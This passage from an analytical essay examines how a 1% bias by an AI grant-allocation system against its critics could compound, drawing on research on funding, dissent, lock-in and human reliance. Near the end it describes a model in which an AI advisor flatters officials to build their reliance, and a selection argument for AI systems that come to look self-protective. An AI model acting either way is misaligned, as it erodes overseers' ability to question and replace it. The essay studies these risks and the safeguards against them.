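Suppose the ministry's handling-cost objective takes a fresh 1% off critics' grants every year, on top of whatever has carried over. Write d for the fresh shortfall and p for persistence:

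next year's shortfall = p × this year's shortfall + d

If p is below 1, the shortfall grows until the amount that fades each year equals the amount added. It then settles at d/(1 − p).

| Year | Persistence 50% | Persistence 90% | Persistence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Eventually | 2% | 10% | Never settles |

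The last column assumes that each cut takes 1% of what the critic still receives, so 20 cuts cost about 18% instead of 20%.

With persistence of 50%, each of the ministry's 500 critics ends up about 2,000 a year short. With 90%, each ends up 10,000 a year short, which could pay for a part-time nurse, but the total of 5 million is only 0.5% of the fund. At 90%, the shortfall takes seven years to get halfway to its final level, and if the ministry then removed the bias, the shortfall would take another seven years to halve. A platform that allocates shifts every week would get halfway in seven weeks at the same persistence.

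### What carries over

The ministry's own budget rules could produce full persistence. Suppose it gives most organisations last year's grant plus 3%, but gives critics last year's grant plus only 2%. Nobody recalculates the old amount, so after 20 years a critic receives almost 18% less than an identical non-critic. If the ministry instead recalculated a random tenth of the grants from scratch each year, persistence would be 90% on average.

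Basing grants on past grants can delay the effect of a bias without enlarging it. To spare organisations sudden changes, a ministry might set each grant at 90% of last year's amount plus 10% of the amount that this year's score would justify. Persistence is again 90%, but a 1% bias in the score now takes only 0.1% off the grant each year, so the shortfall gradually rises to 1% and levels off.

Shortfalls can also carry over through an organisation's results, as they did for the clinics that treated fewer patients after a cut. In research, the link between money and results seems weaker. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared Canadian researchers' funding with their publications and citations over four years. Impact rose only weakly with funding, and larger grants generally brought less impact per dollar. A research institute that lost 1% of its grant might therefore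 publish almost as much as before. This is only a correlation, though, and it may not hold outside research. A legal-aid office that lost its only specialist might take years to recover.

Reputation may last longer than either. Past awards create a "halo effect" on the people who assess new applications, according to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* (2026). A rejection removes this effect, but a 1% smaller grant probably doesn't.

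Organisations can also make up for small losses. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2022), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, warn psychologists against assuming that small effects accumulate just because they recur. People may get used to a repeated influence, act to offset it or return to their usual state. A charity could similarly replace a lost 1,000 by holding a fundraising dinner. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who argues that a small effect will grow to explain why such responses won't cancel it.

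### Organisations close to the edge

Savings can protect an organisation for years, but each withdrawal leaves less for later. So even a shortfall that stays the same size is dangerous to an organisation near closure.

Suppose a charity ends an average year with a surplus of 2,000, but its yearly results vary with a standard deviation of 10,000, and it closes if its savings run out. The standard formula for a random walk with a steady drift gives its chance of closing within 20 years:

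| Starting savings | Without the shortfall | With a shortfall of 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 39% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The grant in this example is never more than 1% too low, but the shortfall halves the average surplus. If all 500 critics were like the poorer charity, about 65 more of them would close. A careful director would cut spending before the money ran out, so these figures probably overstate closures. But the cuts would also leave less money for criticism.

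### Promotion ladders

Some funders make organisations qualify for funding in stages. A charity might need a pilot grant before it can apply for a project grant, and a project grant before it can apply for permanent funding. In the earlier fund with a cut-off, the bias lowered critics' chance of passing from 50% to 46%. If all three grants worked like this and each decision were independent, 12.5% of other organisations would reach permanent funding but only 9.7% of critics would, making critics 22% less likely to get there. With eight stages, critics would be 49% less likely than other organisations to pass them all.

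The decisions are unlikely to be fully independent. Critics who pass a biased first step tend to be better than the other organisations that pass it, which helps them at later steps. If one lasting score decided all three steps, and the cut-off rose each time to let the same shares of other organisations through, critics would be about 16% less likely to reach the top, compared with 22% if the decisions were independent.

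The best-known study of this process is about sex bias in promotions. Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996), in *Male-Female Differences*, simulated a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women at the start. Employees left at random, and the highest-rated people from the level below took their places. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when sex explained 1% of the variation in ratings, and 29% when it explained 5%.

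The 1% in this simulation is the share of variation in ratings that sex explains, so it is not comparable to a 1% smaller grant. It means that men's average rating is about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than women's. Critics in the ministry's fund lose 1,000 on scores with a standard deviation of 10,000, which is a bias about half as large.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that the men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop and requires a constant bias and a low, constant rate of random departures. The bias had less effect when departures depended more strongly on performance. The difference in spread between men's and women's ratings often mattered more than the difference in averages. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising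 high performers might do more to help women reach the top than reducing bias in evaluations.

Martell and Emrich had already qualified the result in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which simulated companies with between 757 and 27,531 managers. Smaller companies tended to have more women in their upper levels, partly because employees there face fewer competitions on the way up. Even with the 5% bias, women held more than 17% of upper-level jobs, the share the researchers had set as their target. When the researchers added a division between line and staff jobs, women's share of chief executives fell to 5% in the largest companies. A small bias may therefore explain only part of a large imbalance.

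Arithmetic about repeated selection can also make a bias seem smaller than it is. In an example from *Little Things Matter a Lot* (Kang, 2024), lawyers must survive a monthly decision for eight years to become partners. Those with a 99% chance of surviving each month become partners 38.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% of those with a 98% chance. But the second group's monthly risk of dismissal is twice as high, which is not a small difference. Kang accepts the criticism that simulations like this are too stylised.

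### Researchers who narrowly missed a grant

Real grants show how much a single loss can affect later success. Sociologists call the tendency of past success to bring further success the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measures it in a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 grants to recent PhDs. The programme ranks applicants and funds everyone above a strict cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same scores, so chance largely decided which of them won.

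Four years later, the narrow winners had received on average €40,000 more in other research funding than the narrow losers. After eight years, the gap was about €180,000, or about €72 for every €100 of the original grant. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

The gap developed partly because narrow losers were less likely to apply for the programme's mid-career grant. 40% of them applied, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, and 10% of the losers won the grant, compared with 26% of the winners. Among those who applied, the success rate was 25% for earlier losers and 44% for earlier winners. The difference in application rates accounts for about 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the calculation method.

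The first grant did not measurably improve the winners' research. Bol and colleagues found no difference between applicants just above and just below the funding line in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. In later competitions, the earlier award may have impressed assessors, or the winners may have had more time to write good proposals.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern in Britain. They followed 814 researchers who had reached the final stage of Medical Research Council competitions for early-career grants. Winners later brought in more research income than losers but did not publish more or receive more citations overall, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. Stavropoulou and Viney adjusted for differences such as age and earlier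 funding instead of comparing applicants on either side of a funding cutoff, so differences they couldn't measure may explain part of the result.

Losing can also help people who carry on. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared researchers who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed them. Those who missed out were more likely to disappear from the agency's funding system, but those who stayed went on to produce work with more impact than the winners did. Failure may screen out less determined researchers, teach useful lessons or motivate people to work harder. If critics react similarly, a fund biased against them would leave fewer critics, but those who remained might be more effective.

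These findings apply to critics who lose a whole grant. A researcher who received 99% of the Dutch grant could still list it on a CV and would have little reason to give up. But in a fund with a cut-off, one critic in 25 loses the whole grant because of the bias. If the Dutch result held there, the later losses would be nearly three-quarters as large as the original ones.

### Early luck in a music market

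Reputation can also magnify differences that begin as luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", and every song began with no downloads in each world.

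In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers listed songs by popularity instead of in random order. But the best songs, as measured by their popularity among people who chose independently, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

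If donors follow each other like this, an excellent clinic would probably recover from an unlucky start, while an average one might not. Salganik and colleagues did not put any group of songs at a disadvantage, so their experiment can't show how much a steady 1% bias would grow. Luck could easily matter more than the bias for any single organisation, but across 500 critics it would largely average out, leaving the effect of the bias.

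### Which resources carry a shortfall forward

Taken together, the arithmetic and the evidence suggest that the danger depends heavily on what the system allocates:

| Resource | What carries over | Likely effect of a 1% bias |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services that people use up, such as meals or bus passes | Usually very little | Stays near 1% |
| Grants that the ministry scores afresh each year | Lost savings and staff | Minor for organisations with reserves, serious for those near closure |
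| Budgets that start from last year's amount | The whole shortfall | Grows until someone recalculates the budget |
| Awards that later funders treat as a sign of quality | Reputation and willingness to apply again | A few critics lose a lot and the rest lose nothing |
| Grants or jobs that people need before they can apply for better ones | Eligibility for the next step | Grows with each step |

Even a shortfall in a resource from the first row can be dangerous to someone with no reserves. A missed meal matters more to a hungry person than to someone with a full cupboard.

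A ministry can lower persistence without knowing whether its system is biased. In the example with random reviews, recalculating a fifth of the grants each year instead of a tenth would lower the eventual shortfall from 10% to 5%. Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should stop showing assessors an applicant's past awards. They also suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might persuade more of them to try again. More frequent reviews take staff time and make grants less predictable, which makes it harder for a charity to keep a nurse or sign a lease. The extra reviews would also do little for critics if the ministry used the same biased system to recalculate the grants.

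## What happens to dissent when one body controls resources

Whether a critic falls silent as its grant shrinks over 20 years depends on what other income it can find. Writers on central planning have argued about this for about a century, because a state that owns the whole economy also pays almost everyone in it.

Critics have made two main objections to economic planning, which Parson (2020) separates in *Max* before imagining an AI that runs an economy. The competence objection is that planners can't know enough to produce what people want. The liberty objection is that a state can't control the means of production without encroaching on its citizens' freedom, however well it plans. Better technology might answer the competence objection, but Parson points out that the liberty objection doesn't depend on technology.

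### Could planners know enough?

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one then can't tell which would take more from the rest of the economy.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. If shops ran out of shoes, the planners would raise the price, and if shoes piled up in warehouses, they would lower it. In principle, this method could reach the same result as a competitive market.

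Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that planners would lack the necessary knowledge. Much of it concerns short-lived local facts, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty, and Hayek wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Markets can still use it. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less without having to find out why.

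Some socialists hoped that computers would solve the problem. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962. The proposal alarmed Washington enough that the CIA set up a task force. In the early 1970s Chile tried to manage its economy from a control room in Santiago, until Pinochet's coup ended the experiment. Lange came to see the market as an outdated computer. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he suggested solving the equations on an electronic one "in less than a second", as the blog Conversable Economist recounts.

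### The revival of 2026

Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, reopened the debate in August 2026 by writing that AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy", in an extract published in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). His main reason is that AI might predict what people want, and what they can produce at what cost, better than prices could.

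Similar hopes exist in China. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has said that big data may make a planned economy possible by revealing the market's invisible hand. Some Chinese Marxist economists are optimistic for a different reason. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis reports that they expect automation to make goods so abundant that their exchange value collapses. Planners would then have less scarcity to manage, even if they were no better at managing it.

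Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, worked out mathematically when central control pays. In their model, the managers of several cafés and a central headquarters all invest effort in the business. Each manager knows things about the neighbourhood that headquarters doesn't. If nobody can transfer this knowledge, managers should own their cafés, because they then have more reason to learn what their customers like. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can use it to coordinate all the cafés. For N identical managers and a headquarters that can handle K cafés at once, central ownership is better whenever

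λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of its normal output that this effort would yield if the manager worked alone. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only five, λ has to be about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a λ of about 1.24 is enough.

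Companies already plan centrally on a small scale. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. But such a company still buys flour and sells cookies at market prices, and a planner of the whole economy would not have those prices.

Sandbu's critics think this would deprive the planner of the data it needs. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* argues that an AI can learn people's preferences from their purchases only while people are free to choose what they buy. If the AI allocates everything, there are no purchases to learn from. A ministry has the same problem when it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The blog also describes American electricity markets, where a central algorithm schedules power stations much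 as Lange imagined, but relies on offers and bids from sellers and buyers to do so.

Other critics emphasise discovery. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) points out that consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, so no database contained the demand for it. An AI could run experiments too, but someone would have to decide which ideas to test and when to give up on them. Thinking Machines, itself an AI company, cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a central planner (quoted in DBx, 2026).

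Political scientists writing for the University at Buffalo suggest that AI systems will never have the right information at the right time. That is hard to know, because retailers' systems already predict things that Hayek expected only a local shopkeeper to know, and computing power is much less of an obstacle than in 1945. But faster computers don't make people report honestly. Parson assumed unlimited computing power and still concluded that an AI that set production quantities would face the bad incentives that hampered earlier planners. He preferred to keep markets and have the AI adjust their prices through taxes and subsidies.

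### What a planner loses with its critics

If planners lack local knowledge, they need people who will tell them when a plan is wrong. In the earlier ministry example, 30% of the 500 critics appeal each year, and these 150 appeals cost 4,000 each, or 600,000 in total. Suppose one appeal in 50 exposes an error that also misdirects 5,000 at each of 100 other organisations. Correcting the three errors found each year then redirects 1.5 million to its proper use. The appeals are worth their cost if at least 40% of that money would otherwise have been wasted, but under an objective that counts only handling costs, they appear as a loss of 600,000.

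These figures are invented. Another 475 organisations appeal each year, so the critics would not be the only ones to find errors. An AI could also find some errors, for example by comparing a clinic's reported patient numbers with hospital records. It would have more trouble noticing that its objective was wrong, because it judges its results by that objective. A research institute that measured something else, such as how many patients were still healthy a year later, might be the only source of evidence that the objective was wrong.

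Dependence on the ministry could also reduce how much organisations learn. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who owns her café studies the neighbourhood partly because the knowledge would still earn her something if she fell out with headquarters. An organisation that can get money only from the ministry has less reason to learn anything the ministry doesn't reward.

A ministry that had weakened its critics might not notice that it was missing their feedback. Appeals would fall, and a system that treats fewer appeals as better would record an improvement. In *Revolution Betrayed*, the exiled Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky (1936) described an extreme version of this silence in the Soviet Union. He wrote that repression had driven thought underground, so that many people kept "two systems of thought, one official and one secret". Planners who heard only the official one would have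 learned little about their mistakes.

### Depending on a single payer

The same book contains the best-known statement of how dependence affects opponents. During the purges of late 1935 and early 1936, the Communist Party expelled hundreds of thousands of members. The police arrested the most active oppositionists, and Stalin advised local bodies, in the newspaper *Pravda*, not to give the others work. Trotsky wrote that where the state is the only employer, "this means death by slow starvation". By "this" he meant Stalin's instruction. People often quote the sentence with "opposition" in place of "this", which wrongly suggests that having a single employer is enough to starve its opponents.

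Hayek's version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he called economic control "the control of the means for all our ends", in a passage reproduced on Quotewise. Whoever controls all the means has to rank the ends, and so decides what people can pursue. He had made this argument in a 1939 monograph, which DBx (2022) quotes in *Bonus Quotation of the Day*. For example, a ministry that pays for all legal aid has to decide how much lawsuits against it are worth, and so sets its opponents' budget even if it tries to be fair.

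Milton Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* argued for having many payers. In an essay of the same name (reprinted 1981 in *Capitalism and Freedom*), Friedman argued that there is an "intimate connection" between economic and political arrangements, and that only some combinations of the two are possible. Dissent costs money because people who want an audience need a meeting hall, airtime or a website. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) explains that under capitalism, if one owner turns a dissenter away, the dissenter can try another or offer more money. If one entity controls every hall and network, the dissenter has no other owner to try.

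Public funding doesn't always have this effect. Many governments pay for courts that rule against them and legal-aid offices that sue them. The danger depends less on who owns the money than on whether one body can withhold it from its critics. Private ownership doesn't guarantee protection for dissent either, because separate funders may use the same AI model. APG warns that an AI monopolist that controlled much of production and worked closely with government would come close to central planning, even though a free market had created it.

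Better planning would not remove the danger, and if it persuaded governments to centralise further, more people would depend on one payer. Acemoglu's example is the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians. He argues that Stalin had enough information to allocate grain differently but used that information to extract as much as possible from the region.

### Venezuela's list of petition signers

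Venezuela has unusually good data on what can happen to ordinary people who oppose their government. Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. The third petition forced a recall vote. In spring 2004, its signatures went into a computer program called Maisanta. Chávez won the vote that August, and the program then spread widely through the public sector. An official could type in a person's identity-card number and see whether that person had signed.

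Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the signers to people in the national household survey. They found that after the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Hsieh and colleagues' 2009 working paper found that the gaps between signers and non-signers were roughly constant from 1997 to 2004, then changed in 2005. It also found no clear drop in earnings among non-signers in the occupations and industries where signers were common, so a general downturn in those jobs is an unlikely explanation.

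Earnings dropped by about 9% for people who had signed the third petition. Those who had signed only the first or second lost nothing measurable, although a pro-government legislator had posted their names on his website. The third petition was the only one in Maisanta, which suggests that opponents lost earnings when officials could look up their signatures in seconds, though perhaps officials cared more about the petition that had forced the vote. A list of critics that an auditor compiled to protect them could be misused in the same way.

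Signers did not starve, though Trotsky's oppositionists might have. The share of signers in public-sector jobs fell by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth, while the share in informal jobs, which usually pay worse and are less secure, rose by 2.8 points. Only about 17% of workers were in the public sector before the petitions, so most signers had other possible employers. This fits Friedman's argument, but comparing two such different countries can't prove it.

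The punishment probably harmed the economy too. Hsieh and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly 3.4% of the country's output, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. About a third of potential voters in the survey had signed, and the calculation assumes that workers and employers split the value of a good match equally, so that the total loss is twice the lost wages.

The study measures what signers lost, not whether they stopped opposing Chávez. The signers also opposed a president rather than an allocation system, so they are not critics in the sense used here. The study's estimate of the fall in earnings has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, so it would have missed a 1% loss even with some 200,000 observations from a national survey.

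### Advertising money in Argentina

Newspapers are a closer parallel to the ministry's critics, because they can expose a government's errors and many also take its money. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) studied Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each day's front page covered corruption scandals involving the current national government. The study compared the monthly totals with the government's spending on advertising in each paper.

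In months when a newspaper got more government advertising, it gave government scandals less space. An increase of one standard deviation, or 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices, was associated with about half a front page less coverage per month. This could mean that governments advertise in friendly newspapers, which Di Tella and Franceschelli call the "affinity" explanation. To test it, they compared each newspaper only with itself under the same president. This cut the reduction to 0.23 of a front page. Allowing for gradual trends within each presidency cut it further, to about 0.14, and made the estimate less certain. Advertising had no such correlation with coverage of scandals that did not involve the government.

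This pattern fits what Di Tella and Franceschelli call a "collusive" arrangement, in which newspapers play down scandals in return for advertising. But they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The government may have cut advertising after hostile coverage without changing what the newspaper printed next. It may also have preferred not to place its ads beside corruption stories.

In some cases, officials have used government advertising to punish newspapers. In December 2002, the *Río Negro* newspaper covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Argentina's Neuquén province. According to the newspaper, the province began drastically cutting its advertising that same month. The newspaper had to survive for almost five years before Argentina's Supreme Court ruled, in September 2007, that the province had violated its right to free speech.

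In 2005 the Argentine government's secretary of media said that the magazine *Noticias* would get no government advertising because of a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its editor said, its private advertising fell to half its original volume even though its circulation kept growing. Many large private advertisers in Argentina depended on government decisions about tariffs or regulation. If they avoided *Noticias* because the government disliked it, having many private advertisers protected the magazine less than Friedman's argument would suggest.

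The share of advertising income a newspaper could lose varied widely. In the province of Tierra del Fuego, the media got an average of about 75% of their advertising income from government agencies. At the national newspaper *Página 12* the figure was 29% in April 2004, and at *Clarín* and *La Nación* it was below 5%. Nieman Lab reported, from an earlier draft of the study, that larger newspapers were less affected. Even they had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which extended the Clarín group's cable-television licences for ten years.

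*El framing de la economía en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022) provides similar evidence from headlines in 22 newspapers during the 2017 election campaign. Newspapers that carried national government advertising were more likely to present national economic news favourably, especially where the local government belonged to the president's party. This correlation doesn't show that the advertising caused the favourable coverage, either.

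A 1% cut in government advertising would cost a typical outlet in Tierra del Fuego 0.75% of its advertising income and *Clarín* less than 0.05%, so neither would close. Dependence becomes dangerous when the payer can withdraw everything, as Neuquén nearly did, or when small cuts build up for years.

### Fear and the 1% shortfall

In all three countries, much of the punishment was deliberate. Stalin gave advice through *Pravda*, Chávez warned on national television that the names of signers would be "registered for history", and an Argentine official announced his decision. These cases show what can happen to opponents who depend on one payer, but they are not evidence that an AI system would unintentionally steer money away from its critics.

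These cases may also lead us to overestimate how much an unintended shortfall would silence anyone, because deliberate punishment works partly through fear. A billboard in Caracas that told people their vote was secret but their signature was not could deter someone who never lost a day's pay. An editor who has seen what happened to the *Río Negro* may drop a story before anyone threatens him. A shortfall of 1,053 that no director notices can't frighten anyone, so it can weaken critics only by leaving them with less money.

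That would change if people found out about the bias. Deliveroo's riders were reluctant to strike because they knew that missing a shift would lower their ranking, whether or not the company intended this. If a newspaper revealed that the ministry's system paid less to organisations that appealed, some directors would stop appealing to protect their grants. Publishing the finding without correcting the bias could silence more critics than the missing 1% had.

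## How an allocation system becomes hard to replace

Even if an allocation system's critics have all gone quiet, a minister can still scrap it because it costs too much or because voters dislike it, so weak critics alone don't make a system hard to replace. Systems might become hard to replace if opponents also lose their say in the decision, if the ministry comes to depend on them, or if only those with strong defenders remain in use.

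### When opponents leave the electorate

James Michael Curley served four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. He gave his poor Irish supporters playgrounds, bathhouses and city jobs, let richer districts decay, and insulted the city's Anglo-Saxon Protestants, many of whom moved to the suburbs. Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, argue that policies like his can keep a politician in office by driving opponents away, even as the city grows poorer.

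In their model, voters belong to two groups, and the mayor belongs to one of them. He taxes each member of the other group and passes the money to his own, though some of it goes to waste. The waste costs him votes, because the losers lose more than the winners gain. But the tax also makes some of the losers leave. In the simplest version, a small tax raises his share of the vote if

(m × v) / (π × (1 + π)) > ((1 − σ) × k) / (2 × (1 − p))

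π is the number of opponents per member of his group, m is how fast that ratio falls as the tax rises, and v is the strength of group loyalty. On the other side, σ is the share of the tax that reaches his group, k is how strongly voters react to gaining or losing money, and p is the chance that his challenger comes from his own group.

Suppose a city has two groups of 50,000 voters, and the mayor wins 80% of his own group and 30% of the other, or 55% overall. His policies then drive out 10,000 members of the other group and anger the rest, so that only 27% of those who remain vote for him. His overall share rises to 56.4%.

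In this model, bad policies become more attractive when residents can move away easily and leaders plan far ahead, the opposite of what economists usually expect. Boston was easy to leave because it covered only 48 square miles. New York covered 303, which may be why its mayors didn't try the same thing, though Glaeser and Shleifer call that comparison conjectural.

The historical cases are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, while the US population grew by 63.9%. Yet Curley lost at least five mayoral elections, so the effect didn't reliably keep him in office. In Detroit, the black share of the population rose from 44% to 76% between 1970 and 1990, while the city lost about a third of its people and its unemployment rate roughly doubled. Coleman Young, the city's first black mayor, won by four percentage points in 1973 and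 beat his last white opponent by 32 points in 1981.

Glaeser and Shleifer aren't sure that Young meant to drive white residents out. The car industry was declining, people were moving to suburbs everywhere, and many white residents were hostile to him from the start. But whatever makes opponents leave, the voters who remain are friendlier.

Intent affects which policies a city gets. A mayor who wants to win will look for the tax that drives out the most opponents while losing the fewest votes. A ministry's system with an unintended bias doesn't search this way, so its shortfall stays wherever the objective and the data happen to put it. A different unintended bias could just as easily drive away the system's supporters.

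A 1% shortfall would also change the electorate very little. In the earlier example of charities with small savings, 39% closed within 20 years without the shortfall and 52% with it. If every organisation in the fund were like them and nobody replaced those that closed, critics would fall from 5% of the survivors to 4%. A change that small would rarely decide a vote among grant holders on keeping the system. The staff of a closed charity, perhaps with a new grievance, can also still vote in national elections, whereas a Protestant who left Boston could no longer vote there.

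Critics have more influence through the people they persuade than through their own votes. One research institute that shows parliament how the system fails could matter more than 60 small charities. This route to entrenchment therefore depends on whether the shortfall silences the few organisations that others listen to. It also depends on who decides. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that a wider electorate weakens the Curley effect, as when all of Massachusetts voted on rent control. Similarly, a parliament that answers to the whole country would be harder to reshape through grants than a board of grant holders.

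### Systems that improve as more people use them

Dependence can keep a system in place even if its critics are wealthy and vocal. One cause of dependence is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an economy can then become locked in to a technology that is not necessarily the best.

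Suppose two suppliers, A and B, sell grant software. City councils prefer A and ministries prefer B, each by 10 points. Each user a system has adds one point to its value for the next buyer, because there are more trained staff and fewer undiscovered faults. A buyer therefore chooses the system it prefers unless the other has more than 10 extra users. If councils and ministries arrive in random order, one supplier's lead eventually passes 10, after about 121 purchases on average. From then on, every buyer picks that supplier.

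The chance order of buyers therefore decides the winner, and small subsidies can't reverse the result. If B is 30 users ahead, a council needs a subsidy worth more than 20 points to pick A, and 50 purchases later it needs one worth more than 70. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, adds that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the other technology instead of restoring a balance.

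He also discusses a more common kind of lock-in. People choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and other equipment have adapted to it. A ministry that adopts a grant system might likewise redesign its forms, databases and appeals procedure around it. The shared platform on which Emirati ministries build their agents could have this effect across a whole government.

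A popular system has fewer faults, which benefits everyone, so some of its advantage is deserved. The advantage counts as entrenchment only if a rival with as many users would do the job better. Lock-in also isn't inevitable, because two suppliers can share the market if the benefits of popularity level off after the first few dozen users.

This makes critics' task harder even if the system doesn't treat them badly. They have to persuade many buyers to switch together instead of persuading one ministry to switch alone.

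### Officials who can no longer do the work

A ministry also becomes dependent on the system if its staff can no longer award grants without it. Suppose it employs 40 grant officers when it adopts the system, hires no more, and loses 10% of the remaining officers each year. After ten years, about 14 are left. If a court then ordered the ministry to stop using the system, the ministry could truthfully reply that it had too few officers to read the 10,000 applications.

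Bad automation can speed up this loss. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes an American state where denials of applications for assistance rose by 50%. The state's remaining employees had to correct the system's mistakes. Many burned out and left the profession, so the state had fewer people who could do the system's work.

Officials may also stay in their jobs but stop questioning what the system recommends. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this could happen with an AI that can only give advice. The central quantity is reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. It changes from round to round:

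next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly the advisor's message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The advisor's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the advisor approve more readily. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second choice loses some approval now but gains more later.

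Whether an advisor gains by building reliance depends on γ, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. In Oberman's example, each round of building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Reliance never fades, and full reliance adds one point of approval per round. Under these assumptions, the advisor gains only if γ is above about 0.909. By his formulas, an advisor with a γ of 0.95 would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice 47% of the time, and then stop. With a γ of 0.99, it would continue for 229 rounds and reach 90%.

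If one round is one application, a grant officer who handles 20 a day would get through 64 rounds in just over three days. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and aren't estimates of real behaviour. Oberman proves what the best strategy is for an advisor with this reward, but doesn't show that any system in use has learned it. The closest behaviour researchers have observed is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

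The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. Inspectors learn little by checking before launch that officers rarely follow the advice, because the advice itself changes how often officers follow it. Wiping the system's memory and resetting the user's reliance to zero often enough removes the system's incentive to build reliance. In the example, with a γ of 0.95, an advisor never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose later. The ministry could impose one by making officers decide a fifth of cases without seeing a recommendation. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of earlier advice, such as the closure of a clinic.

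Oberman also points out that the people who enforce a cap use the system themselves and may come to rely on it too. His model leaves out the loss of skill, which neither safeguard would prevent. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, so it may overstate the danger for experienced officers.

An officer who knows a clinic's work is the person most likely to notice when the system recommends an odd grant for it. When officers stop questioning the system, a clinic that is granted too little loses that safeguard.

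### Survivors that look self-protective

A single system with an unintended bias has no tendency to find the allocation that best protects it. A large number of systems might, if governments keep some and scrap others. The argument has four premises:

1. Systems differ in how much they give to their critics and to their defenders.
2. Organisations that gain from a system help to defend it, and critics who lose money oppose it less effectively.
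3. This affects which systems governments keep, beyond any difference in how well they work.
4. A surviving system keeps its tilt, and governments that need a new system tend to copy or extend a survivor.

If all four conditions hold, then after many replacements the systems still in use will tend to be those that reward their defenders and weaken their critics. These systems would seem to protect themselves, although no engineer designed them to and no system represents its own survival as a goal.

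The résumé experiment offers some evidence for the first premise, since the models in it penalised sceptics of AI to very different degrees. But nobody appears to have measured how systems differ in how they treat their own critics.

Evidence from the Argentine newspapers partly supports the second premise. They covered government scandals less when they got more government advertising, though the money may not have been the cause. There seems to be no evidence that the premise holds for a loss as small as 1%.

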